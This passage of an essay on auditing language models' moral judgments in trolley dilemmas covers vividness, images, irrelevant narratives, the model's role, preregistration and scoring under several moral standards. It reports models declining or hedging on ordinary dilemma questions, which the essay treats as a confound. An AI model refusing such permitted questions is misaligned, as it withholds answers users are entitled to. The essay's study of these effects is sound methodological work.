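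The opposing view is that a plain description can leave readers unaware of something important. "One person will die" is accurate, but someone can read it without taking in what the death involves, much as a patient can agree to "some discomfort" and later feel misled. On this view, a vivid description may correct an error that the plain one caused, in which case the change in judgment is an improvement.

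The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Bartels quotes, predicted that as examples came closer to "realism and specificity", audiences would increasingly accept the utilitarian answer on reflection. Bartels found that vivid detail had the opposite effect, but the vivid versions mostly added detail about the harm the agent would do. Hare was talking about examples that were realistic as a whole, and about what people would think after reflection.

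The second view is right that understanding a harm takes more than knowing that it will happen. It supports describing everyone's fate fully, however, and gives no reason to describe only one person's. It also applies less clearly to a language model. An auditor can give the model the plain version and ask what the collision would do to the man. If the model already predicts the injuries and the pain, a paragraph about them tells it little, and missing information is a poor explanation for a large change in its verdict. (The model may still fail to use what it can predict, so this check can't rule the explanation out.)

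### Choosing the baseline

Suppose a model approves of turning the trolley in 70% of runs with a plain description and 50% with a vivid one. Depending on which description is the baseline, either vividness lowers approval by 20 points or plainness raises it by 20. When the facts are the same and A is zero, the model fails either way, but the minimal pair doesn't show which answer needs correcting. A developer who trains the model to give the 70% answer every time has assumed that the plain description was the fair one.

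Auditors also have no text without emotional content to use instead. Christensen and colleagues shortened their dilemmas and removed technical terms, but the average arousal rating in each of the 16 categories was still between 5.58 and 6.24 out of 7.

Christensen and colleagues show how to justify a choice of wording. Earlier research had found that the word "kill" made people favour inaction, while "save" made them favour action, so they put both words in the second paragraph of every dilemma and kept them out of the final question. In a dilemma about an overloaded helicopter, for example, the final question is about throwing one patient out to keep the others in the air. In another dilemma, they deleted a passage that made the victim, the foreman of a nuclear plant, look responsible for the accident. The passage affected more than style, because it gave readers a reason to think he deserved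 less protection.

An auditor could instead use the wording that users are likely to write, especially when testing a model for a particular job. A hospital's incident reports and a frightened relative's message describe the same injury very differently. For a general test of moral judgment, equal detail about everyone affected is easier to defend because it doesn't favour either side of the dilemma. The auditor should choose the baseline before collecting the model's answers and explain the choice in the report.

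### Dilemmas shown as images

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of pictures with their 2026 benchmark, Moral Dilemma Simulation, which contains 84,240 samples. They gave the samples to six models in three forms. In text mode, the model read a short description. In image mode, it saw a scene in the style of a sandbox video game, with the dilemma's text embedded in it. In caption mode, the model first described the picture and transcribed its text, then decided from what it had written. Comparing captions with images is meant to separate the effect of seeing the picture from the effect of having more detail. In every mode, the model could answer only yes or no.

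Images made most of the models less responsive to the number of lives at stake. With text, LLaMA-3.2-90B's probability of acting rose from about 0.1 when acting would sacrifice ten lives for every one saved to 0.6 when it would save ten for every one sacrificed. With images, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio. LLaVA-v1.6-34B rarely acted on text and nearly always acted on images, regardless of the numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash remained responsive in all three modes, and the larger of two Qwen models was more consistent than the smaller, so models that accept images don't necessarily have this problem. Developers have since released newer models.

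Images also weakened the models' reluctance to use harm as a means. The table compares LLaMA's figures for captions and images with its figure for text. It again converts each figure into a chance of acting when the harm is a means, assuming a 50% chance when the harm is a side effect.

| Mode | Change in log odds when the harm is a means | Chance of acting, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Text | −0.42 | 40% |
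| Caption | −0.24 | 44% |
| Image | +0.06 | 51% |

More than a third of this shift already appeared in caption mode, where the model decided from words, so the picture itself can explain only part of it.

Yang and colleagues call both changes failures, saying that images suppress the weighing of consequences and erode "deontological prohibitions". A consequentialist would agree that the first is a failure, since a model that ignores the difference between saving one life and saving ten ignores what matters most. A follower of Quinn's doctrine, who also weighs the number of lives, would agree too.

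The second judgment depends on the dispute over harm as a means. For a consequentialist, A is zero, so LLaMA's reluctance in text mode was the error and the image almost removed it. The consequentialist could still object that the model answers the same dilemma differently in different formats, but would want to correct the text answers, while a defender of double effect would want to correct the image answers. Neither should give LLaMA much credit for its near-zero figure, because in image mode it also stopped responding to the number of lives. It may simply have been using less of the information in the dilemma.

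Yang and colleagues suggest that images trigger something like people's fast, intuitive thinking. That explanation fits the reduced sensitivity to numbers better than it fits the change in using a victim as a means. In Amit and Greene's experiments, visual imagery made people less willing to sacrifice someone for the greater good, whereas images made LLaMA more likely to use a victim as a means.

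A simpler possibility is that the models read the embedded text less carefully when they had to decide at once. LLaMA could transcribe at least 98% of the text accurately in the two sets of dilemmas behind these results, but a model that can transcribe a sentence may not use it when giving a one-word answer. An auditor could test this by showing the same text as an image with no scene around it. If the shift remains, it comes from the format and has little to do with vividness.

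### Emotional material from outside the case

When the emotional material has nothing to do with the dilemma, the choice of moral theory matters much less. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short narratives and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. They tested the narratives on small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and on GPT-4.1. One unpleasant narrative describes a drunk man who smells of urine and grabs your sleeve outside a train station. A neutral one describes brushing your hair after a party.

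The researchers took several steps to keep this material irrelevant. They removed narratives about extreme events, such as a death in the family, because grief might excuse someone from ordinary duties. They also removed stories with a moral lesson and images of people or animals. When a narrative came before a dilemma, they put the word "Later" between them so that the two would read as separate events. They concede that they can't show the material is irrelevant for every purpose, because relevance depends on context.

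In one test, the models judged 500 everyday situations as good, acceptable or wrong. The table shows the average probability of the answer "wrong".

| Model | No narrative | Neutral narrative | Unpleasant narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51% | 47% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44% | 52% | 75% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56% | 43% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55% | 61% | 87% |

The neutral column is needed to separate the effect of emotion from the effect of adding any narrative. GPT-4.1 condemned 32 points more after an unpleasant narrative than after none, but it also condemned 6 points more after a neutral one. The remaining 25 or so points are better evidence of a response to emotion.

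In another test, the models chose between two actions in scenarios with a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. Llama's probability of choosing that option fell from 96% to 66% after an unpleasant narrative, but it also fell to 75% after a neutral one and 74% after a pleasant one, so most of the drop came from adding any text, whatever its tone. GPT-4.1's probability barely changed, from 100% to 99%. In scenarios without a clear answer, neutral narratives changed the models' choices almost as much as unpleasant ones did. The images had similar but weaker effects on the three models tested with them.

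Vividness is the clearest spurious cue, whether it shifts verdicts through emotion or just by adding text. A drunk man at the station earlier in the day doesn't change what will happen to the hit-and-run victim, what anyone owes them, or whether helping would use someone as a means. Only a standard based on people's immediate judgments might allow such a detail some effect. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so, though critics dispute such findings. An auditor who accepted them would still need evidence that people's verdicts shift as much as the models' did, and few people would defend such a shift once they noticed it.

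*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* reported a more favourable result with the same kind of narrative, but it compared lists of moral features instead of verdicts.

Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made Gemma and Llama more sensitive to it. Letting Qwen reason before answering also made little difference. In one case, Qwen's reasoning treated an earlier experience with an untidy roommate as a clue to the user's mood, and so to what the user might do. The prompt had asked "Which of the following would you do?", and a bad mood is relevant to predicting someone's behaviour even when it is irrelevant to what they should do. An auditor can avoid this ambiguity by asking which action is right.

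## Whether the model is judging, advising or acting

The wording of a question also determines whose act the model is considering. An auditor can ask whether Joe may push the workman, whether the user should push him, or whether the model should. Most moral standards were written for human agents, and they fit some of these roles better than others.

| Role | Typical question | Who would use force | Whose limits matter |
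|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | "May Joe push him?" | Joe | Joe's |
| Adviser | "Should I push him?" | The user | The user's, plus any limits on giving such advice |
| Agent | "Should you push him?", or control of a robot | The model, if machines can use personal force | The model's, if it is a moral agent, and those of the people who built and deployed it |

### Force without muscles

Personal force comes from the agent's muscles, and a language model has none. This doesn't matter when the model judges Joe or advises a user, because any personal force would come from a human. Giving advice is much the same act whether the user would use a pole or a switch, so force should change the advice only if it changes what the user is morally permitted to do.

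The definition doesn't work well when a model controls a robot. Taken literally, it implies that a robot never uses personal force, because electricity drives its motors much as an explosion drives a bullet. An auditor could count the motors as muscles instead, but it isn't obvious why a robot arm on the bridge would be part of the model's body while the trapdoor is equipment. People are born with their arms, which makes the distinction easy for them, but a model might move the arm and open the trapdoor with the same kind of command.

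Continuous control might distinguish shoving the man from dropping him through a trapdoor. To shove him, the model has to sense his weight and adjust to his resistance, whereas it can open the trapdoor with a single signal. But if control or resistance matters morally, the auditor can vary it directly. The arguments that muscular force shouldn't matter when humans act also count against inventing a mechanical counterpart. An auditor who uses human judgment as the standard would still need to ask people about a robot that shoves and a robot that opens a trapdoor.

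The other features carry over more easily. A robot can physically touch someone. Whether a plan needs the man's body doesn't depend on who makes the plan, and a description can be vivid whether the model is judging, advising or acting.

### What a judge or an adviser inherits

Many deontological limits concern what each agent does personally. Under such a limit, I may not kill one person even to stop others from committing two murders. Philosophers call these limits agent-relative, and it is unclear how they apply to a model that only comments on other people's acts.

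If Joe may not use the workman's body to stop a trolley, then "Joe may not push him" is true whoever says it. A judge who says Joe may push him is mistaken, even though the judge hasn't broken the limit on what Joe may do. So a model isn't justified in judging Joe by outcomes alone just because it lacks a body, or even moral agency.

The limits on what a user may do also limit what an adviser should recommend, since advice to do something impermissible is bad advice. But advising is also an act. Someone might think a passer-by may turn the trolley and still decline to tell a stranger to do it, perhaps because they can't check the story. A model can reasonably be more cautious about "Should I?" than about "May Joe?" for the same reason. That reason doesn't justify more caution about a pole than a trapdoor, so it should lower approval of both and leave the allowed effect, A, at zero. Harm as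 a means is a harder case, because an adviser who recommends the footbridge plan is also relying on the man's body to stop the trolley, so a follower of Quinn could object to the advice as well as to the push.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose an adviser that takes account of the user's own principles and values. A would then depend on the user. The adviser should tell a believer in double effect, but not a utilitarian, that using the man counts against the plan. An auditor could test this by stating the user's principles in the prompt. The proposal suits choices that mainly affect the user better than the footbridge case, where the man who would die never agreed to the user's principles.

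When the model acts, the limits apply to it directly only if it is a moral agent. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) adopts a definition on which moral standards govern a moral agent's actions, and adds that the agent must choose to be guided by them. If the model doesn't meet this definition, the limits still apply to the people who build or deploy it, just as a man who trains a dog to knock people off bridges can't excuse himself by saying that the dog isn't a moral agent.

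Designers might claim more latitude because they choose a policy before anyone knows who will be in which position. If six people are equally likely to occupy each position, a robot that always sacrifices the one cuts everybody's risk of death from 5/6 to 1/6, so all six might agree to the policy in advance. But the same calculation supports letting surgeons kill healthy visitors for their organs, so a deontologist who rejects the surgeon's policy needs some further reason to accept the robot's.

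### The same dilemma in different words

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked two OpenAI models for advice. They named the trolley problem or the footbridge dilemma without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" or "Should I push the person off the bridge?", and required a yes-or-no answer and the number of deaths. In 1,000 runs of each dilemma, GPT-4o said yes to the lever 41.5% of the time and never said yes to the push. The reasoning model o1-mini said yes to the lever in 99.2% of runs and to the push in 40.1%. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT's answers had become more utilitarian as its logical abilities grew, but acknowledged that they hadn't varied the prompts.

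In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (March 2026), Johannes Himmelreich repeated the study with four OpenAI models and then compared four versions of each prompt. The table shows the percentage of yes answers in 100 runs per version. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are not reasoning models.

| Model and case | Original "Should I?" | "No or Yes" order | Scenario described | "Morally permissible?" |
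|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, switch | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini, switch | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini, switch | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o3, switch | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| GPT-4o, footbridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, footbridge | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3, footbridge | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

In the switch case, all four models approve almost every time once the prompt describes the scenario or asks about permissibility, so reasoning doesn't explain the difference that Pfeffer and colleagues found there. The footbridge result partly holds. Both reasoning models sometimes approve of the push, but o3-mini approves between 2% and 71% of the time, depending on the wording. GPT-4o-mini usually calls the push permissible but advises against it. These answers are consistent, because an act can be permissible without being what someone should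 do.

Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's 14% approval rate to safety refusals triggered by the request for advice. In 69% of those runs, the model either declined to answer or discussed the dilemma without choosing. But this explanation is incomplete. The version that described the scenario also asked "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o said yes every time, so a request for advice can't be enough to cause the refusals. GPT-4o also said no to the original prompt in 17% of runs, so leaving out the unclear answers raises its approval rate only to 45%, still far below 99%.

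In another version, the question was "Should you pull the lever?", which makes the model the agent. GPT-4o said yes in 38% of runs, no in 59%, and gave no clear answer in the rest. When the dilemma was named but not described, it almost always approved as a judge, but approved in fewer than half of its clear answers as an adviser or agent. These differences may not come from the role alone, because "permissible" and "should" are different questions. An auditor can isolate the role by describing the case in full and asking whether it would be right for "Joe", "me" or "you" to push the man.

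### Refusals that look like verdicts

Counting every refusal as disapproval can create an effect that isn't there. Let y be the share of yes answers and r the share of refusals. If every refusal hides a verdict, the model's approval could lie anywhere between

y and y + r.

On the original prompts, o3-mini always approved of pulling the lever. For the push, it said yes in 2% of runs and refused to answer in 86%, so its approval could be anywhere from 2% to 88%, and the drop between the cases anywhere from 12 to 98 points. When the prompt described the cases, o3-mini never refused, and the drop was 29 points. A drop of 98 points would be far larger than the 30 to 42 found in people, while 29 is within sampling error of that range. An auditor who counted refusals as disapproval could therefore have concluded that o3-mini exaggerates a human reaction.

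Discarding the refusals doesn't solve the problem, because they may not be a random sample. When Himmelreich reversed the answer order on the footbridge prompt, o3's refusals fell from 55% to 28% and its "no" answers rose from 40% to 66%, while its "yes" answers hardly changed.

Pfeffer and colleagues examined o1-mini's refusals and thought that restrictions on violent content were the most likely cause. Such restrictions are especially troublesome for an audit of personal force, because shoving a man with a pole sounds more violent than pressing a switch. They could therefore lower approval in the very version that contains force, and the auditor would mistake the model's response to a violent request for a response to force.

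A refusal rule can also produce a plain "No", which looks just like a moral verdict. GPT-4o almost always answered the footbridge question, and it said no nearly every time. It also denied that the push was permissible, which is evidence against a rule that covers only advice. But a broader rule against endorsing violence would explain these answers as well as a moral judgment would.

Before naming a feature as the cause, the auditor therefore needs controls that keep the violent wording but change whether the act is wrong. In one control, the agent shoves the man with the same pole to get him out of the trolley's path. If the model won't approve of that either, its refusal to push him into the path is weak evidence that it objects to killing. Another control reverses the meaning of the answers, so that "Yes" means leaving the man alone.

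Himmelreich tried the second control on the switch case. o3-mini reversed its answers completely, as it should have. GPT-4o-mini still said "yes" in 91% of runs, although "yes" now meant not pulling the lever, so its perfect approval rate on the original prompt may reflect a tendency to say "yes". *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports the opposite tendency in models that favoured inaction and answered "no" more often than "yes".

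The date of a test can also affect the result. On 5 March, GPT-4o answered yes to the original lever prompt in 30% of 1,000 runs. Nine days later, the same version of the model answered yes in 14% of 100 runs, a difference too large to put down to chance. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or in other software around the model, but hadn't recorded the identifier that might have revealed one. An auditor who ran one prompt of a minimal pair on each date could have wrongly attributed a 16-point difference to the feature being tested. Alternating the two prompts in the same session largely prevents this.

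### What people expect of machines

People may want a machine to act differently from a person in the same position. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle describe a 2015 experiment by Malle and colleagues. A repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine can divert a runaway train carrying four miners onto a side rail, where it will kill one. Participants were more willing to demand the sacrifice from the robot. For the repairman, 49% thought it wrong to divert the train and 15% thought it wrong to do nothing. For the robot, the figures were 13% and 30%.

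Later results are less clear. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave the mine dilemma to 1,002 American adults, and 71.1% thought diverting the train was permissible whether a man or a robot did it. They also cite thirteen studies that Malle's group published in 2025, which found similar norms for both. The remaining difference was that people blamed robots more than humans for doing nothing.

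A small change in the story had a larger effect. When Chen and Xie added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, only 61.8% of participants said that it could divert the train. When the question was about the engineers instead, 62.9% said the engineers could program it to do so. Chen and Xie suggest that participants may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or to leaving such a decision to a machine. A developer who follows people's judgments about a robot may therefore lose their approval once they consider who programmed it, if the original story didn't mention that.

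An auditor needs to know whether people respond differently to a *feature* when the agent is a machine. A general dislike of robots' decisions cancels out when the auditor subtracts responses to the case without the feature from responses to the case with it. Scheutz and Malle come closest to making this comparison. They rewrote the mine story so that hitting the single miner slows the train, which makes his death a means, and gave it to 199 people. Of those who judged the man first, 39% called his action wrong, and of those who judged the robot first, 33% called its action wrong.

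Compared with the 2015 figures, disapproval fell by 10 points for the man and rose by 20 for the robot. Taken at face value, these changes suggest that using the miner as a means counted against the robot and in favour of the man, which is hard to believe. Scheutz and Malle point out that their version also put more stress on saving lives, and that some readers of the earlier story may already have seen the death as a means. By contrast, Chen and Xie cite a 2023 study by Chu and Liu in which more people said that a robot should sacrifice someone as a means than said that a human should. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* found that people disliked the utilitarian choice in the footbridge case whichever kind of agent made it. None of these results provides a usable figure for A.

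The evidence on advisers is better. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read advice from human experts or AI advisers. The dilemmas included smothering a crying baby to hide from soldiers, where the death is a means, and redirecting poisonous gas from six patients to one soldier, whose death is a side effect.

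Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones. They also trusted utilitarian advisers less in the means dilemmas and more in the side-effect ones, and this pattern didn't differ detectably between human and AI advisers (p = .82). Part of the pattern reflected agreement with the advice, but after Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement, participants still placed more trust in advisers who rejected the sacrifice, whether human or AI. People therefore distinguished means from side effects in much the same way for both kinds of adviser, which supports using the human A for an AI adviser too.

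Advice also affects what people think, as the title of *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) indicates. A model with a distorted response to some feature of a dilemma could pass that distortion on to many users through its advice, and its judgments could then appear to match theirs in a later survey.

### Whether machines need their own standard

Myers and Everett also found that people expect AI to make utilitarian decisions. This doesn't show that people want it to, because "expect" can mean predict as well as demand. Someone can predict that a machine will decide by counting lives while hoping that it won't. The distrust of utilitarian advice in the means dilemmas suggests that many people do both.

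According to *Innocence over utilitarianism*, people hold robots to a utilitarian standard specifically when the alternative is to do nothing, so they don't seem to expect robots always to save the greater number. When a robot had to rescue either one innocent victim of an accident or the two people who had caused it, participants judged rescuing the innocent victim more favourably.

A moral theory can justify a separate standard for machines only if they differ from people in a relevant way. A machine may predict outcomes more accurately, but the auditor removes that difference by stating the outcomes. A model also runs in many copies, so each of its choices is closer to a policy than a person's choice is. This is a good reason to care about predictability and misuse, and perhaps to give an acting model firmer rules than a judging one. It doesn't explain why it should be worse, or better,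 for a robot to push someone than to open a trapdoor.

Auditors can use human judgment to set a separate standard for a model that acts, because the aim is then to match people's views about a robot. The auditor would have to put the robot in both versions of the dilemma, tell participants whether engineers programmed it, and ask what it should do, since questions about blame or likely behaviour can get different answers. Participants should also know what kind of machine they are judging. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016), in *Which robot am I thinking about?*, found that people answering such questions seemed to picture a mechanical robot, which is a poor stand-in for a chatbot.

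## Reporting an audit when the standard is disputed

Consequentialists, defenders of double effect and ordinary people disagree about how far a model's approval of a killing should fall when the victim's death is a means. Instead of choosing between their standards, an auditor can take the pluralist position, scoring the same answers under several named standards and publishing every score. The auditor then calls a cue spurious without qualification only if its effect is unjustified under all the standards. For any other finding, the auditor names the standard, as in "spurious if only outcomes matter".

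*Measuring the Machine* (2026), which compares models' outputs with survey data on people's values, takes a similar view. It holds that accuracy scores and averages can't resolve fundamental conflicts of value, and that evaluation instead "makes the tensions empirically visible". An agent also has to choose an action. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025) describes a system that writes out what each of several ethical viewpoints recommends, then picks the action with the highest combined score. An auditor doesn't have to make that choice and can report each viewpoint's recommendation separately.

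Many cues count as spurious under every standard. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) produced harmless variations of a dilemma by prompting a language model to change one trivial detail, such as the weather, the decor or the time of day, without changing relationships, intentions or outcomes. The unpleasant stories that Shaw and colleagues placed before their dilemmas are another example.

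The pluralist position isn't neutral, because someone has to choose which standards to include. If the list included a theory on which rain excuses killing, an auditor could no longer call the weather spurious without qualification. A reasonable rule is to admit a standard only if someone has published a defence of it or measured the population it describes. That rule still excludes some moral views, so the auditor should explain the choice.

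### Picking the flattering score

When an audit reports results under several moral standards, the developer can cite whichever one makes its model look good. It could cite an absolute ban on using people as a means if the model refuses every footbridge push, or consequentialism if the model pushes.

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, describe the same problem in tests for discrimination. Researchers have many measures of an algorithm's fairness, and some can't be satisfied together. In data on the use of medical care, 4 of 12 measures indicated a bias against white people and the other 8 a bias against Black people. An engineer could support either conclusion by reporting only one measure.

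Auditors can fix their standards and predictions in advance through preregistration, which means publishing a time-stamped plan before collecting data. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that the plan cover the prompt variations, the model version and settings, the analysis, and the limits of the claims. Researchers should also state in the plan how they will handle the large number of comparisons, since some will look significant by chance.

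Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that a researcher can try out prompts on a released model before registering the plan, and nobody would know. They propose registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks in which the true effect was zero, using 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings. A combination that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on the other.

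The second result is less impressive because many of the false effects were probably noise that would have disappeared anyway. The threshold for a false effect was 53 answers out of 100, and chance alone would give 50 on average and 53 or more about 31% of the time. But the results suggest that choosing a prompt on one model gives little advantage on the next, and the average wait for a new model was only about two weeks.

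This protocol suits an outside researcher better than a developer, who can test the next model privately before its release. It also doesn't work for questions about a model already in use. To test such a model, an independent auditor could write new wordings and withhold them from the developer until the test is over.

A developer can preregister only the standard its model will pass, so the auditor has to register the full list of standards and report the model's score on each. Meding and Hagendorff are wary of publishing every fairness measure, because contradictory results can make fairness seem merely relative. They would report only measures with a sound justification, though they accept that reporting all of them can reveal hidden moral assumptions. Revealing those assumptions is a large part of a moral audit's purpose, and a rule for admitting standards keeps the list short.

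### Crossing force with means

The data also have to suit all the standards. The switch and footbridge cases differ in too many ways for that, so a better design independently varies whether the agent uses personal force and whether the victim is harmed as a means.

An auditor can extend the trapdoor case in which a man and a weight drop together. Here the weight is a crate, the trapdoor is at the edge of the footbridge, and the agent can save the five only by dropping both the man and the crate.

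| How the agent makes them fall | The crate is heavy enough to stop the trolley | The crate is too light, so the man's body has to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the trapdoor with a switch beside them | Side effect, no force | Means, no force |
| Sweeps both off the edge with a pole | Side effect, force | Means, force |
| Pushes both off by hand | Side effect, force and contact | Means, force and contact |

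Every version states that the agent knows the man will certainly die and the five will certainly live. The man has no warning and no chance to resist. The first two rows vary force and means independently, and comparing the pole with the hands isolates the effect of contact.

The crossing shows whether the effect of force depends on the role of the harm. This dependence is the interaction:

I = [J(means, force) − J(means, no force)] − [J(side effect, force) − J(side effect, no force)].

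If I is zero, force has the same effect in both columns. Philosophers who argue from pairs of cases have often similarly assumed that a feature adds the same moral weight wherever it appears. Kagan (1988) criticises that assumption in *The additive fallacy*. A feature might matter only in combination with another, so an interaction isn't an error in itself. Each standard has to predict how large the interaction should be.

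### Wordings and refusals

The auditor should word every version in several ways, because a change in wording can change the verdict. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked them to agree or disagree with a proposal, such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". They counted agreement with the first, or disagreement with the second, as approval of the act. When "should" became "should not", the approval rate of four small open-weight models rose from 24% to 77%. It rose from 25% to 34% for American commercial models and fell from 37% to 21% for a group of mostly commercial Chinese models.

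Part of this instability came from the answer format. Human coders read 102 responses that the agree-or-disagree scoring had counted as approval, and found that 39 didn't support the action, including 25 that opposed it. The coders used five categories, which would also suit a trolley audit: supports the action, opposes it, considers it permissible but not required, is uncertain, or gives no valid answer. GPT-4o-mini was a poor substitute for the coders. It matched them on 81% of responses but never used the categories for uncertainty or no valid answer.

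An approval rate can depend heavily on whether the auditor includes responses that make no definite recommendation. Of the 31 trolley responses that Dasdan and colleagues collected from Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, 19 recommended intervening, one recommended not intervening, and 11 made no definite recommendation. The approval rate for intervening is 61% of all responses but 95% of the definite ones. An auditor who publishes all three counts lets readers calculate either figure.

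A thousand runs of one prompt can't replace testing more wordings, because they measure only how the model responds to that prompt, however precisely. With ten wordings and a hundred runs of each, the auditor can calculate every effect within each wording and report how much it varies between wordings. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* also recommends repeating the test on different dates and recording the identifier that the provider returns for its system configuration.

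### An invented example

The following figures are invented. For each of the four crossed versions, a model gives 1,000 definite answers spread over ten wordings, and 1,000 people give their judgments. "Force" here means the use of the pole.

| Version | Model approves | People approve |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect, no force | 90% | 82% |
| Side effect, force | 86% | 82% |
| Means, no force | 70% | 74% |
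| Means, force | 30% | 50% |

Force lowers the model's approval by 40 points when the harm is a means but by only 4 when it is a side effect, so the interaction is 36 points, compared with 24 for people. The next table shows how the gaps score under three standards.

| Drop in approval | Model | People | Only outcomes matter | Quinn's doctrine | Excess over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means instead of side effect, no force | 20 | 8 | Rejects | Allows | 12 |
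| Means instead of side effect, with force | 56 | 32 | Rejects | Allows a drop, but no larger than without force | 24 |
| Force, when harm is a side effect | 4 | 0 | Rejects | Rejects | 4 |
| Force, when harm is a means | 40 | 24 | Rejects | Rejects | 16 |

Under the consequentialist standard, every gap is unjustified, since the same people live and die in all four versions. Even the 4-point drop is larger than its margin of error of about 3 points, if the answers are independent.

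Quinn's version of double effect allows the 20-point drop for harm as a means without force, but not the further 40 points when the agent uses the pole, because the agent needs the man's body just as much with the switch. On its own, the 56-point drop in the second row would satisfy the doctrine, which implies some drop. The auditor can see the problem only by comparing that drop with the 20-point drop in the row above.

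Under the human standard, only the excess over the human figure counts as spurious. That excess is 12 of the 20 points for means and 16 of the 40 for force. The 4-point excess in the third row is within the margin of error once the auditor includes the uncertainty in the human figures. With only 100 answers per version from the model and 100 from people, the excesses of 12 and 16 points would also be within the margin of error.

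The auditor can now report what all three standards agree on. Under these standards, 40, 40 and 16 points of the force effect are spurious when the harm is a means, so the auditor can call at least 16 points spurious without qualification. The other 24 are spurious unless the standard is people's immediate judgment. The auditor can't call the 20-point drop when the harm is a means spurious without qualification, because Quinn's doctrine allows all of it.

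People can agree that a model's result is wrong and still disagree about how to correct it. Suppose the auditor replaces Quinn's doctrine with an absolute ban on using people. A defender of the ban would find 70% approval of harm as a means far too high, and so would want a much larger drop than 20 points. The consequentialist wants no drop at all. A change that satisfied one would make the model worse by the other's standard. The auditor should therefore call an effect spurious without qualification only if the correction goes in the same direction under every standard.

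### Directions without sizes

The example depends on a weakness in the theories. Only the human standard specifies how large the drop should be. Quinn's doctrine implies a drop but not its size, so one point would fit it as well as 20.

Percentages also fit moral theories badly, because a theory classifies an act as permissible or impermissible, not as deserving approval in 70% of runs. A consequentialist who thinks the agent should save the five would want 100% approval in all four versions, so the model's 90% in the first is also too low. A model that approved in 30% of runs in every version would have no gaps between versions, but the consequentialist would consider it worse than the model in the example. The auditor therefore needs to publish the approval rates as well as the differences between them.

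### Weighting the standards

An auditor could combine the scores by assigning each theory a credence, meaning a degree of belief that it is true, and averaging the scores weighted by those credences. Philosophers have developed this idea for people who are uncertain what morality requires. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018) argues that such a person should choose the act with the highest expected choice-worthiness. An act's choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a theory, and its expected choice-worthiness is the average across theories, weighted by the person's credence in each. The paper makes this claim only for theories that measure choice-worthiness numerically and on a comparable scale.

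The trolley cases show why that condition matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* imagines someone who divides their credence equally between classical utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent. By the utilitarian theory, killing one person to save five is better than doing nothing by four lives. Let K be the badness of breaking the ban, measured in the same units. The expected choice-worthiness of killing, compared with doing nothing, is

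0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × K.

This is positive if K is below 4 and negative if it is above 4. But neither theory specifies how many lives a broken ban is worth, so the calculation can't be done. If K is infinite, as an absolutist might say, even a 1% credence in the ban rules out killing one person to save any finite number. *Accounting for Context* (2026), which applies moral credences to AI, acknowledges that maximising expected choice-worthiness can give such influence to theories the agent thinks unlikely.

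Several proposals try to create a common scale. One treats the difference between the best and worst available options as equally large for every theory. In a choice between only two options, this amounts to a vote weighted by credence, because how much better a theory rates one option than the other no longer matters. Another equalises the variance of each theory's scores over all possible options, which requires deciding how to count those options. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) also uses an analogy with voting to handle theories that only rank options.

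These methods may help someone who has to act. In an audit, however, a weighted total would hide the disagreement that the separate scores show, and it would depend on credences that readers may not share. If the auditor publishes the separate scores, readers can weight them by their own credences.

### An audit with an undefended label

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show in *Pull or Not to Pull?* why a report should name its standards. They gave 14 models 27 scenarios from the online game *Absurd Trolley Problems*, each under ten prompts. One prompt gave no moral guidance, and the others told the model to follow an outlook such as utilitarianism, fairness or familial loyalty. They say they measured, among other things, sensitivity to "ethically irrelevant cues".

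Ding and colleagues use kinship, species and bribery as cues. Their examples are replacing a lobster with a cat and a stranger with a friend. They give no argument that these differences are irrelevant, and both examples are open to dispute.

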